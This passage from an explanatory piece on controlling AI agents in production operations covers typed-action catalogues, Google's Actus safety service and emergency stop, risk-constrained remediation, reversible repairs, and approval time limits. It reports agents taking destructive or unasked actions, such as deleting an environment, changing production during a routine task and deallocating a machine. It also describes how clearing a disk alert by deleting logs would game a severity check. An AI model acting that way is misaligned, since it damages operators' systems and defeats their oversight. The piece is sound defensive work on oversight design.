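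Outages can also happen when every component works as designed. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the rewritten edition of Google's book, has a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails. The Kiro case may be similar, since the role granted the rights it was set up to grant and the agent tried to resolve the issue it was given.

It is hard to find out why an agent chose an action, because its own explanation afterwards is weak evidence. The record of its commands and their results is more reliable. Reviewers can also restore a copy of the system and run the agent from the same point twenty times, which is impossible with a person. If the agent deletes the environment in eight of those runs, they have found a tendency, but even if it never does, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

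Google has automated part of this work. In one example from Papapanagiotou and colleagues, AI Operator misdiagnosed an incident, and another model critiqued its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. A model might miss the same errors as the agent it is judging. Google keeps the agent that writes a program strictly separate from the one that tests it, and the same separation would make sense for postmortems.

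### A worked review: an administrator shell for the full disk

Suppose the shop's team wants its agent to handle the full-disk runbook and asks for an administrator shell on the orders database server, with root and database superuser rights. The team's answers are made up for this example.

| Question | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst command this access permits? | Deleting the whole database, and any backups whose credentials are on the server | High risk |
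| How much of this access does the runbook need? | Four steps only read, and one drops a single slot | Far too broad |
| Whose name will appear in the logs? | An administrator account that the engineers also use | Fail |
| Does a second person approve changes before they run? | No | High risk |
| Can the agent do a dry run? | Not for dropping a slot, and not for most shell commands | Fail |
| What would stop a series of bad commands? | An engineer could close the session, if she is awake | Fail |
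| Would the tool refuse a disastrous command? | No | Fail |
| Can the agent get around its controls? | Yes, an administrator can change settings and delete logs | Fail |
| What if nobody knows whether the replica is coming back? | The runbook doesn't say | Add an instruction to stop and call the engineer, and have software enforce it |
| Has the team practised recovery? | Yes, it restored a backup last month in four hours | Pass, if the agent can't reach the backups |
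| Could something simpler prevent the fault? | Yes, a limit on how much log a slot can hold back | Try this first |

The reviewers refuse shell access but approve a separate account for the agent with PostgreSQL's monitoring role, which is enough to measure the log and find the inactive slot. The agent can write the command to drop `orders_replica_2`, and the on-call engineer will run it once she knows what happened to the replica. The team can later request permission for that one operation if it still wants the agent to drop slots itself.

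## How can an agent act on live systems within fixed limits?

Suppose the shop's team goes back to the reviewers to ask permission for one operation, dropping a single replication slot. An engineer writes a small program, `drop_retired_slot`, which holds the database credential. The agent can give the program only a slot name and an incident number, not a command, and the program runs its checks before it touches the database.

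Such an operation is called a typed action. It has a fixed name and a fixed set of parameters. The agent chooses the action and fills in the parameters, and ordinary software validates the request and carries it out. "Drain this cell" and "roll back this release" are other examples. An agent whose credentials only let it use a catalogue of typed actions can do more than propose commands, but much less than it could with a shell.

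The engineer might give `drop_retired_slot` these checks:

| Check | Mistake it stops |
|---|---|
| The name matches exactly one slot | Dropping every inactive slot |
| The slot has been inactive for at least three days | Dropping the slot of a replica that is rebooting |
| Two other replicas are up to date | Leaving the primary without a standby |
| An engineer has listed the replica's machine as retired | Dropping the slot of a replica that is due back from repair |
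| The program has dropped no other slot in the past 24 hours | A series of wrong requests |

The agent can't delete files from `pg_wal` this way, because the catalogue has no such action. For the retired-machine check, the engineer records what she knows when she scraps the machine, so nobody has to wake her later to ask.

If an engineer lists the wrong machine as retired, the agent could still drop a slot that a returning replica needs. The team would then spend several hours rebuilding that replica while the other two kept running. That is roughly the most damage the action can do in a day, whatever the agent's reason for requesting it.

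### What the checks catch

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tests typed actions on security alerts. The model can choose to block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script for which the software has a template. The software then writes the command. It checks that the action is on the list, that each argument has the right form, and that the finished command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that a shell would interpret.

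The researchers injected 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. Of these, 36 correctly blocked the attacker's address. In another, the model was right to kill a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The software would have rejected that request because the value wasn't a process number.

In the other four, someone was misusing a valid account, and the model proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled the account. Koutidis and colleagues count this error as contained because blocking an address is on the permitted list, but the attacker could still log in from another address. Checking an argument's form also can't distinguish the attacker's address from a customer's. All 41 actions were waiting for manual approval and none ran, so the test has no results on repairs.

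### One request at Google

Google routes its agents' changes through a service called Actus. Suppose AI Operator, the agent that responds to production alerts, decides to drain a cell that has started returning errors. The cell is invented, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the steps, though they don't give a strict order for the checks:

1. The agent looks up the available mitigations in a registry, which Actus filters for the situation.
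2. It sends a request to drain the cell. Actus fills in the missing parameters and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. Actus does a dry run of the plan.
4. It checks that the action is aimed at an open incident.
5. It checks for other actions in progress. Two agents draining different cells could each find enough spare capacity for one drain when there isn't enough for both.
6. It assesses the risk. Google's risk evaluation considers current deployments, the remaining error budget, other incidents and the time of day.
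7. If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, Actus withdraws the permission to act unattended and asks an engineer to approve the plan.
8. Actus carries out the plan and keeps checking whether it has succeeded or failed.

AI Operator then waits for a set period. If the alert hasn't cleared, it investigates again and looks for another mitigation.

Engineers also have an emergency stop, the "Red Button", which lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke permission for unattended execution everywhere. This helps with a drain, which engineers can stop halfway, but it would do little about a deletion that finished before anyone pressed the button.

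Requiring an open incident would stop an agent that began changing production during a routine task, as one did at PocketOS, but not an agent that has misdiagnosed a real incident, because the incident is open and the request looks justified. The check after the action has a similar weakness, since deleting old log files by hand would also clear a full-disk alert.

Traffic drains that engineers start from Google's AI command-line assistant go through the same safety service. AI Operator currently uses the service with human approval for critical operations and unattended for minor incidents. Google's goal for unattended repair is limited to routine problems, such as a local shortage of capacity or a known temporary failure. The paper doesn't explain how Actus calculates the risk score or how often it sends a request back to a person, so it's unclear how much of the unattended work is completed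 without human involvement.

### What an agent must show before it acts alone

Google lets an agent act alone only on particular kinds of incident, and only after the agent's repairs match those confirmed by experts. It repeats this test every night on recent incidents. A language model grades the agent's investigation, and fixed rules grade its final action.

The confirmed repairs come from on-call engineers. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, the system suggests what the mitigation was, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This is much less work than writing a label afterwards. But a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is slightly wrong, and Google would then grade its agent against an incorrect label.

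Microsoft's advice to customers is less demanding. It suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the kinds of alert where the team always approves. An alert that fires twice a week would produce at most eight approvals in that time. Even if all eight proposals were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

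*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from Elastic, which sells monitoring software, warns against removing the approval step because a few runs succeeded. It recommends tracking how often reviewers decline or edit a proposal, whether the service improved after the action, and how often the team had to roll back. These are better measures than the approval rate alone, because whether the service improved doesn't depend on how carefully the reviewer read the proposal.

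### Reads, writes and deletions

Under Microsoft's production rule, reads run, changes wait for approval, and deletions are blocked. The rule is simpler than Google's, needs no risk score, and is easy for an auditor to check.

But it classifies actions by the kind of command, which is only a rough guide to the damage they do. On the shop's server, the agent couldn't delete the reserve file, even though that file exists to be deleted in an emergency. Lowering `max_slot_wal_keep_size` to one gigabyte counts only as a change, so an engineer could approve it, even though it could cut off any replica more than one gigabyte behind.

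Microsoft is building a guard, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that scores the operation, the target and the evidence together. It considers how severe the operation is (restarting a machine is milder than deallocating it), whether the target is a disposable test machine or one that production depends on, and whether the evidence shows, for example, an unresponsive host or only a check that never ran. Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and has published no results for it.

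Evidence is probably the hardest of these to score. In an example from Microsoft's *execute mitigations*, an alert leads the agent to a web app whose memory use has reached 94%, and the agent proposes a restart. It cites two hours of rising memory use, no recent deployments, and a similar problem in January that a restart fixed. The rising memory use is a current reading, but the January case is only a precedent, and a similar precedent led Microsoft's agent to deallocate a virtual machine with two safety checks missing. The guard would have to collect the current readings itself, because the agent's summary would repeat any mistakes the agent had made.

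People may not agree on the scores either. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), researchers hand-labelled 125 agent actions, weighted towards hard cases, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or needing to be blocked (31). Raters agreed only moderately on the labels, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters were language models playing different people, so the figure is only weak evidence of how well real engineers would agree.

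An approval also needs a time limit. If an engineer agrees at three in the morning that the agent may drop `orders_replica_2`, her approval shouldn't still be valid in the afternoon, after the replica has come back. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates a monitor that blocks a destructive repair if the approval is missing or stale, but its four runs are too few to show how often the mechanism fails. In Elastic's product, the approval step waits indefinitely unless the team sets a time limit on the whole workflow, and Elastic advises teams never to treat silence as consent.

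### Choosing whether to act at all

The most detailed test of risk scoring comes from Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*. Their system chooses between running a repair, calling a person, waiting for more evidence and doing nothing. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, it tries to

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ ε.

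Here r is +1 if the system resolves the incident, 0 if it makes a partial repair or calls a person, and negative if a repair fails. The cost c is 1 when a repair fails or makes matters worse, and ε is the highest rate of such repairs the operator will tolerate.

For each possible repair, the system estimates three risks:

- the blast radius, from a map of which services depend on which
- the chance that nobody could reverse the repair in time
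- the uncertainty, from how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome

It rejects a repair if any of the three is above its limit. A success estimate alone would miss differences in blast radius and reversibility. In the paper's example, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of working, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache.

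Dai and colleagues tested the system on a demonstration railway ticketing application with 41 services, 11 kinds of injected fault and 12 possible repairs.

| Method | Incidents resolved | Wrong repairs | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Imitation of past operators | 75.8% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| Learning from past incidents, no safety limit | 77.8% | 13.8% | 49.5% |
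| Learning with one overall safety limit (CPO) | 77.6% | 13.2% | 28.4% |
| Learning with one overall safety limit (basic CMDP) | 77.1% | 14.2% | 22.1% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Full system, three risks merged into one | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Full system, no risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| Full system, fixed threshold for calling a person | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |

The full system made 39% fewer wrong repairs than the runbook, but the formula averages over all decisions, including those the system hands to a person. On that reading, for every 100 decisions the system carried out 63.5 repairs and got 11.2 of them wrong. About 17.6% of the repairs it ran were therefore wrong, compared with 18.3% for the runbook, which never hands over to a person. Most of the improvement thus comes from running fewer repairs. The count of resolved incidents also includes those that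 a person resolved after the handover.

The full system compares more favourably with the other learning methods. When the researchers tuned each method to send about 34% of decisions to a person, the full system had a wrong-repair rate of 11.4%, compared with 13.8% for the next best method. It seems better at picking which cases to hand over.

In practice, the measured rate could exceed the limit ε. It was 11.2% with ε at 10% and 7.8% with ε at 5%. Dai and colleagues say their argument about controlling the rate is not a formal guarantee. An operator who can accept at most 5% would have to set ε below 5% and measure the result.

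In one incident, a network fault cut off the payment service, and the runbook called for a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress and spread to six other services. The system rejected the restart because its irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeded the 0.55 limit. It drained connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds. A slightly lower estimate would have allowed the restart.

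The system also sends fewer decisions to the engineers on call when they are busy. At a load of 0.8, it sent them 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% under a fixed threshold. Google's service does roughly the opposite. It returns to human approval when production looks abnormal, which is often when engineers are busiest. Google's choice seems safer for a large outage, when a wrong repair can do the most harm. But if an overloaded engineer approves almost everything, her approval adds little protection. It might be better to limit the agent to easily reversible actions until the load falls.

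### Undoing a repair that fails

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed around reversing its own changes. Stratus records the state of the live system, then runs a repair of at most 20 commands. Afterwards it calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, missed service targets and unhealthy machines. If the score has gone up, Stratus reverses the commands, starting with the last. Only one part of Stratus can make changes at a time, so an undo can't interfere with a new repair.

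Stratus blocks any action it cannot reverse, or replaces it with one it can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead.

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Stratus solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab. When the researchers allowed only one attempt per problem, it solved two. When they allowed more attempts but no undo, it solved three, because each new attempt started with any damage the last one had done. The sample is small, but the gap between three and nine is large. Stratus also solved 9 of 18 problems in ITBench, though it apparently solved eight of those by restarting programs, the shortcut that ITBench's grading allows.

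*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, recommends making agents' actions reversible, and STRATUS is the only work it cites for this.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity is never higher after a repair than before it, provided that every undo is perfect. The proof covers only the states before and after a repair, so severity can still rise during one. In one of their examples, a bad upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15, and customers would have noticed the disruption in between. The guarantee also depends on what the severity score measures. If the agent removed old files from `pg_wal`, the disk alert would clear, the score would fall, and Stratus would keep the change. An engineer who noticed in time could still find the files on the backup volume.

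Many ordinary repairs have effects that no undo can reach:

| Action | What an undo can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Draining a cell | The traffic | Requests that failed while other cells were overloaded |
| Changing a setting | The old value | Whatever happened under the new value |
| Restarting a program | A running program | Anything held only in memory, such as unsaved sessions or evidence of a leak |
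| Sending a message | Nothing, though a correction can follow | The fact that people have read it |
| Dropping a replication slot | A new slot with the same name | Log files that the primary has since removed |
| Deleting data | Whatever is in a separate backup | Anything written after that backup |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that if AI tools help developers release dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back to an earlier release to undo a faulty change may also remove security fixes made after it. They recommend being able to switch off the faulty feature on its own.

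A person also has to check that an undo step is possible. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for responding to agents' mistakes, reports that some recovery rules written by GPT-5 contained steps that couldn't work in practice, such as "restore deleted file". The paper concludes that people need to validate and correct such rules.

A team can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by adding a step. Before dropping `orders_replica_2`, `drop_retired_slot` could copy the 410 gigabytes of old log to another disk, so that a returning replica could catch up from the copy. At 200 megabytes a second, copying would take about 34 minutes, which is far too slow during an outage, but the shop had an estimated 26 hours before the disk filled.

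### Faults that no listed action fits

A catalogue helps only with the faults its authors anticipated. If table data is filling the disk, `drop_retired_slot` can't help, and the agent has to call the engineer. Google Cloud describes how a short list can cover more faults by including general mitigations, such as draining traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. These can relieve many faults before anyone knows the cause, but none of them repairs damaged records or removes an abandoned slot.

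Koutidis and colleagues found that their short list favours containing a problem over repairing it. Patching a program or rolling back its configuration would need a longer list or a person. The catalogue that Dai and colleagues used doesn't yet support actions that require choosing a value, such as the version to roll back to, though real repairs often involve such a choice.

If the catalogue includes "run this script" and the agent writes the script, the agent has shell access again. Engineers will be tempted to add a general-purpose action like this for tasks the other actions don't cover.

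A permitted action can also be wrong at the time the agent takes it. If an agent drains a healthy cell by mistake and the other cells have room, every capacity check will pass, because checks cover only the conditions that an engineer thought to write down.

In *Agents in Action*, a talk about automating operations at Google, Peetz and Medrano Llamas list codifying "complex, sometimes opinionated, remediation steps" among the significant challenges, so a catalogue is hard to build even there. Experienced engineers may repair the same fault differently, and they have to agree on one method before anyone can turn it into software. Bilal and colleagues propose that each level of autonomy have a specification of its permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, execution budget, rollback duties and audit record. Someone has to write these specifications and update them as the system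 changes.

### What a small team can do instead

The shop's team can't build its own Actus, and for a rare fault it wouldn't be worth the effort. If an action saves 17 minutes each time a fault occurs at night, and that happens three times a year, it saves 51 minutes in total, about a tenth of the yearly downtime that a 99.9% target allows.

The team could use a catalogue that someone else maintains, such as AWS's list of supported actions, and still run unsupported commands by hand.

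Elastic recommends starting with one recurring signal and one reversible action. In its example, an online shop's checkout fails because one server, `checkout-worker-07`, has old prices in its cache. An agent analyses the logs, and the workflow then requests a person's approval to clear the cache on that server only. The example simulates the action, so a team can practise both approving and declining. To use the workflow for real, the team replaces the simulated step with a call to its own system and stores the credential outside the workflow's text.

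In PostgreSQL, `drop_retired_slot` could be a function that runs with its owner's rights. The agent's account would have permission to call the function but not to drop slots directly. The function's checks could query the database's lists of slots and replicas, plus a small table of retired machines that only engineers can edit. The code might be a few dozen lines long, and a second engineer could review it in an afternoon.

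An even better first action for the shop might be the urgent one, releasing the reserve file and restarting the database after the disk has filled. The database has already shut down, so restarting it loses nothing more from memory. The program needs no parameters, so the agent can't name the wrong file or server. It should run only if the database is down and the disk is full, and it can't release the space again until an engineer creates a new reserve file.
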